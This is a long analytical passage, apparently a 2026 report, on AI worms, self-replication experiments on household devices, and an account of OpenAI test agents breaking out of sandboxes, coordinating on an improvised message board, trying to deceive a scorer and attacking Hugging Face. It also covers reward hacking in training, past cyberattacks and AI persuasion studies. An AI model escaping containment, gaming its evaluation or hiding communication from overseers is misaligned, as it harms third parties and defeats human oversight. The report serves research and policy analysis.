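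Just 44 percent of attempts to take over a machine worked. In two-thirds of the failures, the model had picked a suitable attack but written faulty code. The worm made up for failed attempts by repeating them, since another copy could try the same machine later in a different way. The attempts evidently weren't independent, because about ten machines on average were never taken over during the week. With independent attempts, five tries would have had about a 94 percent chance of at least one success.

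The number of infected machines rose steadily at first, by about three a day averaged over the week, and then levelled off. The standard equation predicts that it would double at regular intervals, which it did not. A network of 33 machines is too small for many doublings, so the experiment provides little evidence of how fast such a worm would spread across the Internet.

The team also set up three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The researchers gave the worm published information about the flaws, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. This is the clearest result on adaptation during use, because the worm had to use information that the model had not seen in training. But the worm had no access to the live Internet, so the test does not show that it would have found the information itself.

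Much of the adapting came from ordinary hand-written code. The model tended to persist with plans that had already failed, so the researchers' program counted failures and made it move on. The program also kept notes and gave the model advice that suited the situation. The model made many mistakes when it tried to install copies of the worm, so the researchers wrote tools for that job. With those tools, it installed copies on 88 percent of the machines it had taken over. According to Guan and colleagues, earlier tests underrated small models because the models lacked information more than judgement. That seems right on these results, though it means that somebody had to do a lot of conventional engineering first. Sometimes the agent, without being told to, rewrote parts of its own code to get past security controls.

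The test network was easier to attack than a real one. None of the machines ran antivirus software or any other active defence, and real networks contain many machines with no known weakness. The main runs also used a shared bank of graphics processors, so a copy could continue without first installing the model. In a separate test with real chips, the worm completed the whole process, including installing the model, in 22 of 32 attempts.

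*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a later preprint, describes the experiment as better evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden. It also says that patching, dividing a network into separate sections and cancelling stolen passwords would all still block the worm's routes. The Live Science headline *You can't patch your way out of it* therefore goes too far. A patch still closes a route, although it may no longer end the outbreak, and a default password has to be changed, not patched.

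A study that appeared in May had already shown language models breaking into web applications and copying themselves to the next machine. The researchers had told the models to replicate and aimed them at deliberately vulnerable systems, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. The Toronto team also chose its worm's goal. Both experiments tested whether models can spread, and neither is evidence that a model would start to do so without being told to.

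### Small models on television boxes

The Toronto worm needed at least some machines with expensive chips. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which Anthropic published on 12 October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether cheap household devices would be enough. They tested the parts of such a worm separately.

First they bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each and split one model across them, because it was too big for one box. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens, or word fragments, per second. At that rate, a 20-word sentence takes about a minute.

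Next they tested whether a small model could get a model running on hardware it had not been set up for. Qwen3.5-9B, which has nine billion weights, succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware, from small developer boards to Macs and data centre chips. In one version, each generation of the model left notes for the next. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* reports that the success rate rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. The weights stayed the same throughout, so the model adapted while in use, and the adaptation lasted beyond a single run.

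Finally, the researchers released an agent into a sealed-off network of eight simulated Android devices. The agent had to find another device, break into it, transfer a model to it, start the model and repeat the process from there. Using the model GLM-5.2, it reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven devices in the other. Models small enough to run on household devices could do many of the individual steps but could not reliably combine them.

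Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms since the early 2000s, argues in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that "self-replicating" is a misnomer. He expects a real network of this kind to install a small, remotely controlled program on each device rather than a full copy of itself.

The details of the last test support him. GLM-5.2, which did the copying, has 744 billion weights and takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server throughout and never copied itself. It installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. The distinction matters because the study warns that such a worm would have no central point to shut down, but the one in the test had the server running GLM-5.2. The Toronto worm comes closer to true replication, since it could install the same model it was using.

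Bailey also called the break-in trivial. Zhou and Freeman had left a maintenance port open on every device, with no password. Real devices are sometimes just as exposed. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech report on the study, explains that some of the television boxes in the Kimwolf network came from the factory with the same port open. But conventional malware such as Kimwolf had already infected very large numbers of these boxes. The test shows that a model can continue an attack once it has an easy way in, but not whether it could break into devices that Kimwolf could not.

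### Mirai, Kimwolf and the size of the threat

Zhou and Freeman mainly claim that AI worms could figure out unfamiliar devices on their own. Bailey replies that malware has run on varied devices for a decade. He co-wrote the standard study of Mirai, a 2016 botnet (a network of hijacked devices) made up of home routers and Internet-connected cameras. Mirai searched the Internet for such devices and tried their default passwords. When its operators used it to flood Sony's PlayStation Network with traffic, they also disabled Dyn, a company that helps computers find websites by name. Many users could not reach Amazon, PayPal, Twitter and other sites.

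Bailey accepts that Mirai could adapt only so far, because each new type of processor required human work, if only to recompile the program. He thinks an AI that automated this work would be new, but that Anthropic had not shown this "in a compelling way". The test on nine types of hardware is some evidence of such automation, though it measured setting up a model rather than fitting an attack to an unfamiliar device. The Toronto experiment is stronger evidence, because the worm had to find a different way into each of many systems with no advance information about what they were.

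He also said that polymorphic worms can change their behaviour, and that an AI botnet would have to retrain its models to do the same. That seems too strict, because a model's output depends on its input as well as its weights. The Toronto worm changed its behaviour from one machine to the next with fixed weights. The objection does hold for the model file, which stays the same as the worm adapts. Tom's Hardware notes that moving files of several gigabytes between household devices would also create a lot of conspicuous traffic.

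Zhou and Freeman used Kimwolf's peak size to estimate how large such a network might become. At 15 boxes per model, two million boxes could run about 133,000 copies. They put the combined computing power at about 40 H100s, which are data centre chips from the previous generation. Buying two million boxes at $55 each would cost $110 million, so the network is a very poor way to obtain computing power unless other people have paid for the boxes.

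The speed of the boxes limits how fast the worm can spread. At the measured speeds, setting up a model on a new host would take 28 to 51 hours with the nine-billion-weight model and 71 to 150 hours with the larger one. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of one agent's time. But each new copy would share the work, so the calendar time would be far shorter. Growing from one copy to two million takes about 21 doublings, which would take a little over three weeks at 28 hours per doubling and just over four months at 150 hours. Both figures assume that every attempt succeeds and that the worm finds new devices at once, so the real time would be longer.

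Unlike Slammer, a worm this slow would give defenders time to act during the outbreak. If infections double every two days, removing about 30 percent of them each day is enough to stop the growth. That might be feasible for office computers, but it would be hard for television boxes, because most owners don't know that anything is wrong. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who teaches at Harvard, told Scripps News that many household devices cannot be patched at all, and that the way to fix a home router is to throw it away and buy a new one.

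Kimwolf's size is also weak evidence of how far an AI worm would spread, because it shows how many devices conventional malware could reach through known weaknesses. An AI worm might reach more devices by finding other weaknesses, or fewer because many of the devices Kimwolf infected have too little memory to take part.

If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. The projection uses a measure of general ability, which may not track this skill. A more capable model would also still run slowly on a cheap computer. Chris Canal, head of the AI testing company EquiStamp, told Engadget that he would have started to worry around the summer of 2027.

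### Cheaper attacks or new ones?

Bailey's broadest objection is that AI in botnets is "not going to do new stuff." He expects it to take over work that people do now, and so change the economics between attackers and defenders. Schneier similarly thinks AI adds speed and scale to an existing risk.

Guan and colleagues call their worm "a fundamentally new threat", but they also explain the threat in terms of the attacker's costs. Until now, an attacker had to choose between having skilled people tailor an attack to one target, which is slow and expensive, and releasing a worm that could hit a great many targets, but only with the few exploits it carried. An adaptive worm could tailor its attack to every target it reached. The paper emphasizes that each further infection costs the attacker nothing, but this was also true of WannaCry. The experiment suggests that tailoring could also become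 almost free.

The two sides mostly agree about what the technology does, but differ over how much changes when something becomes that easy. Anthropic says in The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (2026) that household devices have long been vulnerable, but that agents "may be much more willing than human attackers" to make the effort of taking them over in large numbers. This is plausible, since a program might spend 28 hours on one television box when no criminal would. But Kimwolf's operators had already taken over two million devices without spending that long on each, which suggests that agents would save attackers little effort on the weakest devices. An adaptive worm would probably make more difference on office networks, where machines vary more and tailored attacks currently take the most effort.

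GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports a small survey in which experts estimated the damage from worms in 2026, assuming that a relevant AI capability had become widely available. That assumption roughly tripled their median estimate of the chance of at least one attack costing $10 billion or more, and raised the expected damage for the year two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The report stresses how uncertain such estimates are.

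The evidence for adaptive worms still comes from laboratories. When Anthropic published its study in October, it said, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." Other researchers cannot easily repeat the Toronto experiment, because the team is withholding the worm's code while the university works out how to vet people who ask for it. Criminals have used adaptive agents, as in the JADEPUFFER case, but that agent is not known to have copied itself to other machines.

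## What changes when nobody intended the harm?

The researchers in Toronto chose their worm's goal, and whoever set up the JADEPUFFER agent presumably hoped for the ransom. Defenders can reason about what such people want, what resources they have and what would deter them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face although nobody had told them to. There was no attacker with a motive, yet the agents often found ways around obstacles.

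Describing such behaviour without guessing what goes on inside a machine is easier with a test for goals based only on what a system does.

### A test for goal-directedness

A system is goal-directed if it tends to reach the same outcome by other means when the first means fails. The test is to block one route and see whether the system finds another. William James illustrated the difference between systems that do this and systems that don't in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings drawn to a magnet will press against a card that covers it and stay there, but Romeo will climb a wall to reach Juliet.

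A virus can't find its own way around an obstacle. If an administrator makes every program file read-only, Cohen's simplest virus can't write to any of them, and it has no instructions for dealing with that. The Morris worm is a harder case because it had four ways into a machine and tried another when one failed. But Morris had programmed all four in advance, and the worm had nothing else to try if they failed. A fair test of whether a program can find its own way around an obstacle therefore uses one that its designer did not foresee, such as the directory called "sh" that kept the worm out at Purdue.

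A thermostat can maintain an outcome in a small way. If somebody opens a window in winter, it runs the boiler for longer and the room stays warm. But the boiler is its only way to heat the room, so if somebody cuts the wire between them, the thermostat keeps closing its switch while the room gets colder.

A human hacker has no fixed list of methods. If the target repairs a flaw, the hacker may buy a stolen password, bribe a cleaner or wait for the next flaw to become known. The hacker may also decide the target isn't worth the trouble.

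AI agents vary in how well they find another route when blocked, and repeating the same attempt doesn't count. The JADEPUFFER agent quickly got past a failed login, while the model in the Toronto worm needed hand-written code to move it on from failed plans. So the test applies to the whole agent, including the program around the model. The result is a matter of degree, depending on how many unforeseen blocks it takes to stop the agent.

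### Goals without a mind

A system can pass this test without being conscious or meaning any harm. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The first is to work from its physics. The second is to work from its design, which is how most people know that an alarm clock will ring at seven. The third, the intentional stance, is to treat the thing as if it had beliefs and desires and work out what it would then be sensible for it to do. For predicting a chess program's next move, assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are works much better than following the currents in its circuits.

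Dennett was willing to take the intentional stance even towards a thermostat, though it adds little there because the design explains everything the thermostat does. The same was true of the Morris worm but isn't true of an AI agent, so the intentional stance is often the best method available for an agent. Saying that an agent wanted a password, in this sense, means predicting that it will look elsewhere if the first place it looks is empty. Whether the agent feels anything and who should pay for the damage are separate questions.

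### Why different aims lead to the same steps

Somebody who wants to open a bakery and somebody who wants to sail round the world both need money first. Similarly, passwords, computing power and access to more machines are useful to a computer program for many different aims. Philosophers call getting such things an instrumental goal, because it serves some other goal.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a robot built only to play chess would be dangerous without special precautions. It would resist being switched off and try to break into other machines and gather resources, because all of these would help it play more chess. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), calling it instrumental convergence.

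The argument establishes that such things are useful, but whether a particular system seeks them also depends on what it takes to get them, whether the system can work out their use, and what its training has encouraged. An agent that can fill in a spreadsheet in two minutes gains nothing from administrator rights over the company's servers. If Omohundro and Bostrom are right, agents should seek extra access mostly when they can't finish their task directly. The records of the Hugging Face incident allow a rough check of this prediction.

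### The Hugging Face incident

Most of what the public knows is in two reports from August 2026, one by OpenAI and the other METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts.

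OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, explains that researchers at Berkeley and three other institutions built it from real flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel. In each exercise, the agent is given a flaw in a target program to exploit. To prove it succeeded, the agent must retrieve a "flag", a piece of data hidden on the target.

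OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it left out the classifiers its products use to block dangerous requests. The agents also ran without the product's usual instructions about staying within bounds and the second model that can review risky actions. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with no internet connection.

The trouble had begun in May, in training runs that had nothing to do with hacking. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files in Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent couldn't reach the internet. The agent tried and failed to break out through an internal service that supplied software to all the agents. Four days later another agent, which needed a file about proteins, left a note on the same service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"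 Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. The staff on call traced the alarm to the evaluation but advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the service down. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the routes it had found, wiped the message board and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

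OpenAI had, in effect, applied the test for goal-directedness. Within a day the agents were writing to each other again by a different method. They then reached the internet by exploiting another flaw in the shared service, one that nobody had known about. This is weaker evidence of goal-directedness than it looks, because OpenAI had done part of the main model's training during the weeks when the first message board existed, so the agents may have been repeating, at least in outline, something they had learned in training.

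OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found the message board, and by 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. According to METR, about 95 percent of the agents in the attack used an internal research model. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

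On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face passwords that users had left exposed on the internet, and shared them on the board. Early the next morning it found a weakness in the way Hugging Face processes datasets. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join the attack, and about 700 took part in total. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined.

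The agents ran their own commands on 41 production workers, the parts of Hugging Face's live service that process datasets. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker to having administrator access across several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private collections of code.

Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Some of those agents looked for other ways to continue their tasks, while others gave up on Hugging Face or waited for access to return. A determined human intruder would probably not have mistaken the lockout for a temporary fault.

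Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the company went to the police before it knew where the attack had come from. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI didn't find stolen Hugging Face passwords among its agents' files until 20 July, when it was following up a different alarm.

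### What the agents were after

The early explanation was that the agents had gone to steal the answers. In WVPE's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026), Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, compares them to a student who breaks into the teacher's house for the answer key. METR found that most of the agents focused more on how their work would be graded than on the answers.

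Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have handed in the flags then, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that an automatic scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They tried to find out how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. They thought Hugging Face might hold records of other test runs that would show how it worked.

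OpenAI had never set up such a check. The agents would have passed if they had submitted the flags, so the attack did not serve even their own goal.

METR had an AI model sort the reasons that 100 agents gave in their notes when they joined the attack, during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
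| Solutions, or records of other test runs | 89 |
| Passwords or shared access in general | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

METR did not have time to check the sorting closely, so the smaller differences may mean little. Still, two-thirds of the agents were interested in passwords and access in general, as instrumental convergence would predict.

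OpenAI's figures on the tasks are stronger evidence. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. Time may account for part of the difference, because an agent that solves its task stops working, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they could run. But the figures suggest that the agents mostly looked for extra access when they could not finish their task directly.

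Many of the 198 tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. That is more than 22 percent, but both figures could be right, because OpenAI's version of the test would also have accepted a flag obtained through a different flaw.

The agents often recognised that they were breaking the rules. Their instructions told them to use only the flaw named in the task, and many wrote in their notes that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

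A few agents held back. One recognised that another agent was uploading malicious datasets and decided to stay out of it. Another considered emailing a researcher to ask for a private dataset. It asked the board for permission and dropped the idea when a fellow agent objected that this would be social engineering (tricking a person rather than a machine). METR's search found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

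More surprisingly, some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task, so that the others could learn from the result. They did not seem to be pursuing only their own scores. Some needed persuading, and one message to a reluctant volunteer ends with "please honor commit".

### How training rewarded the cheating

Reward hacking means earning the score for a task by a route its designers did not intend. The way models learn from rewards makes it hard to avoid. In its simplest form, the adjustment that a training program makes after each scored attempt is

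change in weights ∝ R × ∇ log p

Here p is the probability the model assigned to all its actions in that attempt, and ∇ log p is the direction to move the weights to make those actions more likely. R is the reward, for example 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. If the check covers only the answer, a copied answer that passes reinforces the actions that produced it as much as an honest answer does.

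Impossible tasks make the problem worse. Suppose an agent tries a task it can solve 1,000 times, and succeeds honestly 300 times and by cheating twice. Cheating then makes up less than 1 percent of the attempts that training rewards. If the task is impossible, there are no honest successes, and the two cheats are the only attempts rewarded.

OpenAI searched its training records after the incident and found cases of this kind. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way into where the original was stored, copied it and earned the reward. Another had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site, which had no setting for this. It discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to change the time and also earned the reward.

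Most of the cheating was milder, such as looking up answers on public websites. But both cheating and probing of the surrounding systems became more common during the training runs that led to the main model in the attack. The agents had also learned to send messages through improvised channels. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes they carried the habit over to situations where the tool was switched off. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data the agents should not have shared, rose sharply.

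So before the test began, the agents had already practised much of what they did in July. This account comes from OpenAI alone, and METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The account is still more convincing than the idea that the agents suddenly turned against their instructions, because it explains the message board and the cheating as well as the break-in.

### Open tests and closed ones

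A break-in by an agent under test isn't always evidence of goal-directedness. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. A malicious software package from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

If staff mistakenly leave a test connected to the internet, an agent told to attack a fictional company may attack a real one without bypassing any barrier. Such an attack is strong evidence that the staff's precautions were inadequate, but it is only weak evidence that the agent is persistent, unless its notes show that it realised the target was real.

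OpenAI's cases from May include both sorts. The agent with the spreadsheet had no internet access and tried to get it. OpenAI had deliberately given internet access to an agent in a different experiment. On 13 May, while looking for the protein file, that agent used somebody else's exposed Hugging Face password. This was improper, but the agent had not broken out of anything.

More than one model got round its limits. On 19 July an internal OpenAI model with different later training came across secret keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator rights. METR mentions that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards. It also refers to an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, about unsanctioned behaviour in the institute's own hacking tests.

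OpenAI later searched its records for more incidents. In an update on 25 September, quoted in *OpenAI's security fiasco explodes* (Marcus, 2026), the company said it had notified "dozens of third parties". Governments and universities ran some of the websites involved. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, complains that OpenAI called most of the cases lower in severity without giving a total. The notices covered anything from a security control that a model may have bypassed to a website that it may have slowed down, so the number of break-ins is unknown.

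### Was it simply a badly run test?

Many security specialists regard the Hugging Face incident as an ordinary failure of computer security. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, points out that OpenAI let every agent use one shared service that was connected to the network. He writes that engineers have known about this sort of mistake for 30 years and now design sandboxes on the assumption that something will eventually get out. The technology site TechCrunch interviewed specialists who were just as critical, according to a Hungarian summary, Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026). One of them, Martin Boone, said that a sealed test should have had no physical connection to the internet.

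Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that words like "rogue" help OpenAI by drawing attention away from its managers' decisions. They count 64 days between 26 May, when a team at OpenAI saw the message board, and 29 July, when the company shut down the last copy of the model. Their timeline wrongly puts the 1,200 agents in June, when METR counted them between 8 and 13 July. But the rest of their criticism of OpenAI's conduct is hard to dispute. Staff let a run continue after an alarm, and the company concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

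The weak sandbox explains how the agents were able to get out, but not why they tried. A conventional program would have stayed in the same sandbox, because nobody could have written an exploit for a flaw that nobody knew about.

OpenAI's instructions explain only part of what the agents did. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told WVPE that the system "followed specific instructions" and that switching off safeguards was a human decision. OpenAI did ask for complex attacks, but it also limited each agent to one flaw in one target, and the agents noted this limit and went beyond it. The cases from May are even harder to explain by instructions, since nobody had asked those agents to attack anything. Their tasks were to fill in a spreadsheet and find a protein file.

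Another proposed explanation, that the whole story was advertising, can't be the main one, though OpenAI does have an interest in sounding impressive. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, argues in Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’* that OpenAI calls its technology dangerous to convey that it is powerful and worth investing in. But Platformer's *a big week for ai denialism* points out that the models hacked one of OpenAI's own partners and that the company took days to notice. Hugging Face had also announced the break-in five days before OpenAI said anything. Since then, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries, which are a serious burden to take on for publicity.

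The best evidence for the objection comes from a later OpenAI experiment. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack systems outside its task can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's products. In other tests, the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript OpenAI tried it on. If these results hold up, the safeguards OpenAI had left out would have prevented most of the trouble.

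OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, however, and gives the ratio without the rates behind it. Its report also attributes the result to the ChatGPT setup in one passage and to the setup of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in another. Even a hundredth of the original number of agents could matter. If 700 agents joined the attack without the safeguards, a simple calculation suggests that seven would have joined with the safeguards in place. Those seven might never have found each other, but it took only one agent to find the passwords. The experiments also show how much depends on the setup, because the model's tendency remains and can reappear whenever somebody runs the model without the right instructions.

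METR's report can't show how much the safeguards were to blame, because their effectiveness was outside the scope METR had agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI also chose the dates and could remove confidential material, though METR says the text notes any removal that was important to the conclusions. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. METR's findings about motives are less certain than its counts of agents and messages, which are probably sound because it could trace a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them.

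The objection is right that the agents did not choose their final aim. Marcus, in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, takes some comfort that the system was only trying to cheat on a test and had not developed its own motive. But the agents' intermediate aims, such as deceiving the scorer, getting into Hugging Face and helping other agents with their tasks, did not come from their instructions. Nobody at the company chose them, and OpenAI's training had accidentally encouraged some of them.

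None of this excuses the company. Shea-Blymyer told WVPE that the attack showed the highest level of autonomy yet in hacking by a language model. In The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, he also said of some of the accounts the agents had used on other services that it "wasn't so much a breach as the front door was left open". The law has long held people who keep dangerous animals responsible for the harm the animals do, without needing to decide what the animals wanted.

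The immediate damage was limited. Booth notes that it could have been much worse if the agents had got into a hospital or a power grid. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have been willing to do more serious harm in other circumstances.

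## What changes when a system can do many kinds of task?

Malware does harm through the computers it reaches and whatever those computers control. Malware that disables a hospital's appointment system can force staff to cancel operations, but it can't persuade a nurse to do something or plan an experiment. A general AI system can do many unrelated kinds of task. OpenAI's agents worked on spreadsheets and protein files as well as hacking exercises, and similar models can write a fundraising appeal or explain how to grow cells.

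A general system might do harm by persuading people, helping with dangerous science, spending money or misleading those who rely on it. Some of this harm has already happened, some of the abilities have appeared only in tests, and the other risks are supported only by argument. Malware, by comparison, has a much longer record.

### The worst cyberattacks so far

Stuxnet is the best-known case of malware destroying machinery. It changed the speed of centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. The Christian Science Monitor reported that it may have destroyed as many as 1,000 of them in late 2009 and early 2010, when the plant had at most 8,692 installed. The Institute for Science and International Security (2010), an American research group, based this estimate on international inspectors' reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Stuxnet likely took out 1000 Iranian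 nuclear fuel centrifuges* says those reports only support the possibility that Stuxnet was responsible. Iran's president admitted to problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges" but did not name the plant.

Stuxnet's design limited the damage. According to Softpedia's *Stuxnet Possibly Responsible for 1,000 Broken Centrifuges at Natanz*, Stuxnet looked only for motor drives from two companies, one in Finland and one in Tehran, and checked that they ran for long periods at 807 to 1,210 hertz. Few machines other than enrichment centrifuges run that way. An earlier version secretly closed valves in only 6 of the 18 groups of centrifuges in one part of the plant. The reason is unclear, but the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) notes that this could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious.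 Iran also shut down many centrifuges for months, which probably prevented further losses, according to the institute, as quoted in Iran Times. Dawn reported that Iran kept stockpiling enriched uranium.

The most expensive attacks came in 2017. WannaCry, a ransomware worm, infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, starting on 12 May. England's health service cancelled about 19,000 appointments, and the government later put the cost to the service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide loss range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $8 billion. These estimates come from models rather than victims' accounts, so much of the difference between them probably reflects different assumptions.

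WannaCry could spread only to machines without a patch that Microsoft had released two months earlier. It was also programmed to try a certain web address and stop if it got an answer. On the first day, Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed the address in the code and registered it for about $10, without knowing that this would stop most copies from spreading.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. The attackers had hidden it in an update to accounting software that firms all over Ukraine used. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but paying did not bring the files back. The usual damage estimate, $10 billion, comes from a White House assessment whose method officials have not published. The journalist Andy Greenberg, who reported the figure in 2018, listed the losses of six large companies, which add up to about $2.3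 billion. The other three-quarters of the estimate must be losses at less visible victims or guesswork.

NotPetya spread through an organisation's internal network but didn't search the wider Internet for victims, so most of the firms it hit had some connection with Ukraine. Many of them could rebuild. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in about ten days. This took some luck, because the only surviving copy of a vital directory was on a machine in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline.

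Each of these attacks stopped working once people had disconnected, patched or replaced the machines, because the malware had no other way to affect anyone.

### Persuasion

Criminals persuaded people to hand over money and passwords long before AI, and some now use AI to do it, as in the faked kidnapping of 2023. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, that compared AI with skilled people.

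In the first three experiments, members of an online panel rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a British policy proposal. They then exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model that tried to convince them, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

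The AI models moved opinions by about 13 points compared with the control chat, further than any group of people did:

| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers picked at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Most of the debaters came back for eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, but they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Normally it answered within a second and wrote 294 words at a time, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. That let it make about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, compared with 12 when it was restricted. False claims were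 about as closely linked to changed opinions as true ones, and people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they read was false.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

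The effects mostly wore off. When the team contacted participants again in September, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and there was no detectable effect on a new donation.

These experiments measured an AI's ability to persuade, and nobody was harmed. The panel was also paid to take part in the conversation, while most people can ignore a stranger's messages. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an AI would have to get past the identity checks on messaging platforms before it could persuade anyone there. They did not test whether it could get an employee to reveal a password, which would be closer to what a hacker wants.

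Anthropic tests whether its models can run a whole influence campaign. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that a version without safeguards scored in the range the company associates with the second tier of its harmful manipulation scale. Anthropic judged the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test seems to have become too easy.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

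Language models do well in written tests of biology, so some researchers worry that the models could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, used a harmless gene therapy virus to test some of the skills involved. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the Internet but not AI tools, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks without being taught how.

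The main outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed them, compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6 percent).

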